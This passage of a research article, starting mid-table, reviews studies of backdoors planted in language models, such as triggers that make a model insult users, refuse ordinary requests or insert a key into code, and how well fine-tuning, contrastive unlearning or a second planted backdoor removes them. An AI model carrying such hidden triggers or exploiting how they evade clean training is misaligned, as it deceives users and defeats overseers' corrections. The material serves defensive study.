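| Insulting the user | 0.40, 0.59 | 100% | 0–22.5% | 0–1% | 0.5–3% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0.62, 0.86 | 97.5–100% | 92–100% | 0.5% | 0–15.5% |
| Inserting a key into code | 0.19, 0.17 | 98.5–99% | 95–99% | 84–91.5% | 0% |

The insult backdoor shared signals with refusal rather than being isolated in its own subnetwork. Between 16 and 35 percent of its direction's squared length lay in the refusal directions, and removing it damaged refusal. Safety training acts on these shared signals too. The two behaviors may still use different individual weights, since different weights can write to the same direction.

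Isolation does not consistently predict which backdoors survive clean fine-tuning. The code backdoor was the most isolated, but the refusal backdoor, which had the greatest overlap, survived just as well. Differences in how the experimenters planted the backdoors may explain more. The refusal and code models, unlike the insult models, also trained on examples showing when to ignore the trigger, so their backdoors may have been more selective.

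### Bringing the gradient to the behavior

The most surprising result in the table is that the code backdoor survived fine-tuning on examples that contained the trigger. This is probably because those examples never set off the planted behavior. The key appeared only when the trigger accompanied a request for code, and the experimenters had already trained the model to answer other triggered requests normally. Fine-tuning on general requests with the trigger therefore had almost nothing to correct. Fine-tuning on triggered coding requests with clean answers would test this explanation. Adversarial training has the same problem when its search finds only imitations of the trigger.

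Removal can be very fast when the corrective examples trigger the behavior. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models, including some that switched the output to French, German or capital letters. To remove one, they trained for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1 percent of samples, about 200 in all, contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation. A control run of the same length without triggers left the backdoors intact.

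This is close to the control that the persistence experiments lacked, and it suggests that these backdoors did not resist training in general. They could still have been sheltered from clean data, but 20 steps are too few to show how long that protection would last.

Removing one backdoor often removed others as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French one, but removing other backdoors barely affected the one that wrote "MY NAME IS BOB". Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when the two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. Bouger and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that language-switching triggers largely use attention components that already control the output language. Both findings suggest that backdoors rely on shared mechanisms rather than separate, protected subnetworks. However,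 all the triggers were sequences of three uncommon words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern.

Training on triggered examples can remove a backdoor without moving the weights far. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) trained text classifiers to give the same prediction with and without a suspected trigger. They also penalized distance from the starting weights, the reverse of distance-driven detoxification. Removal was worse without the penalty. In one classifier, the share of inputs from other classes that the trigger pushed into the attacker's chosen class rose from 9 to 41 percent. Distance is therefore useful mainly as a substitute for examples that guide training. The method estimates the trigger from suspicious training samples, so it needs access to the poisoned data.

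Training against the attacker's label can fail in another way. Chapagain and colleagues point out that raising the loss on that label lowers its score and raises all the others. The trigger may then push inputs into a different wrong class, and a test that counts only the attacker's label would still show success.

A developer who does not know the trigger can try planting a second backdoor and then removing it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planting the new backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original ones. In some of the other cases, the old trigger started to set off the new action. Training the model to ignore the new trigger then removed almost all the remaining backdoors, even though the training data never contained the original trigger. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a backdoor occupies its own separate directions.

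Edits can also miss a backdoor because they change the wrong layers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tests two trigger-free weight edits on backdoors planted in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. It suggests that developers may have to clean that layer directly instead of editing the layers above it.

Even successful removal may leave part of a backdoor in place. In the two-backdoor experiments, traces of the original trigger were still visible in the middle layers of a model that had returned to answering normally. Kim and colleagues did not test whether further fine-tuning could revive the removed backdoors.
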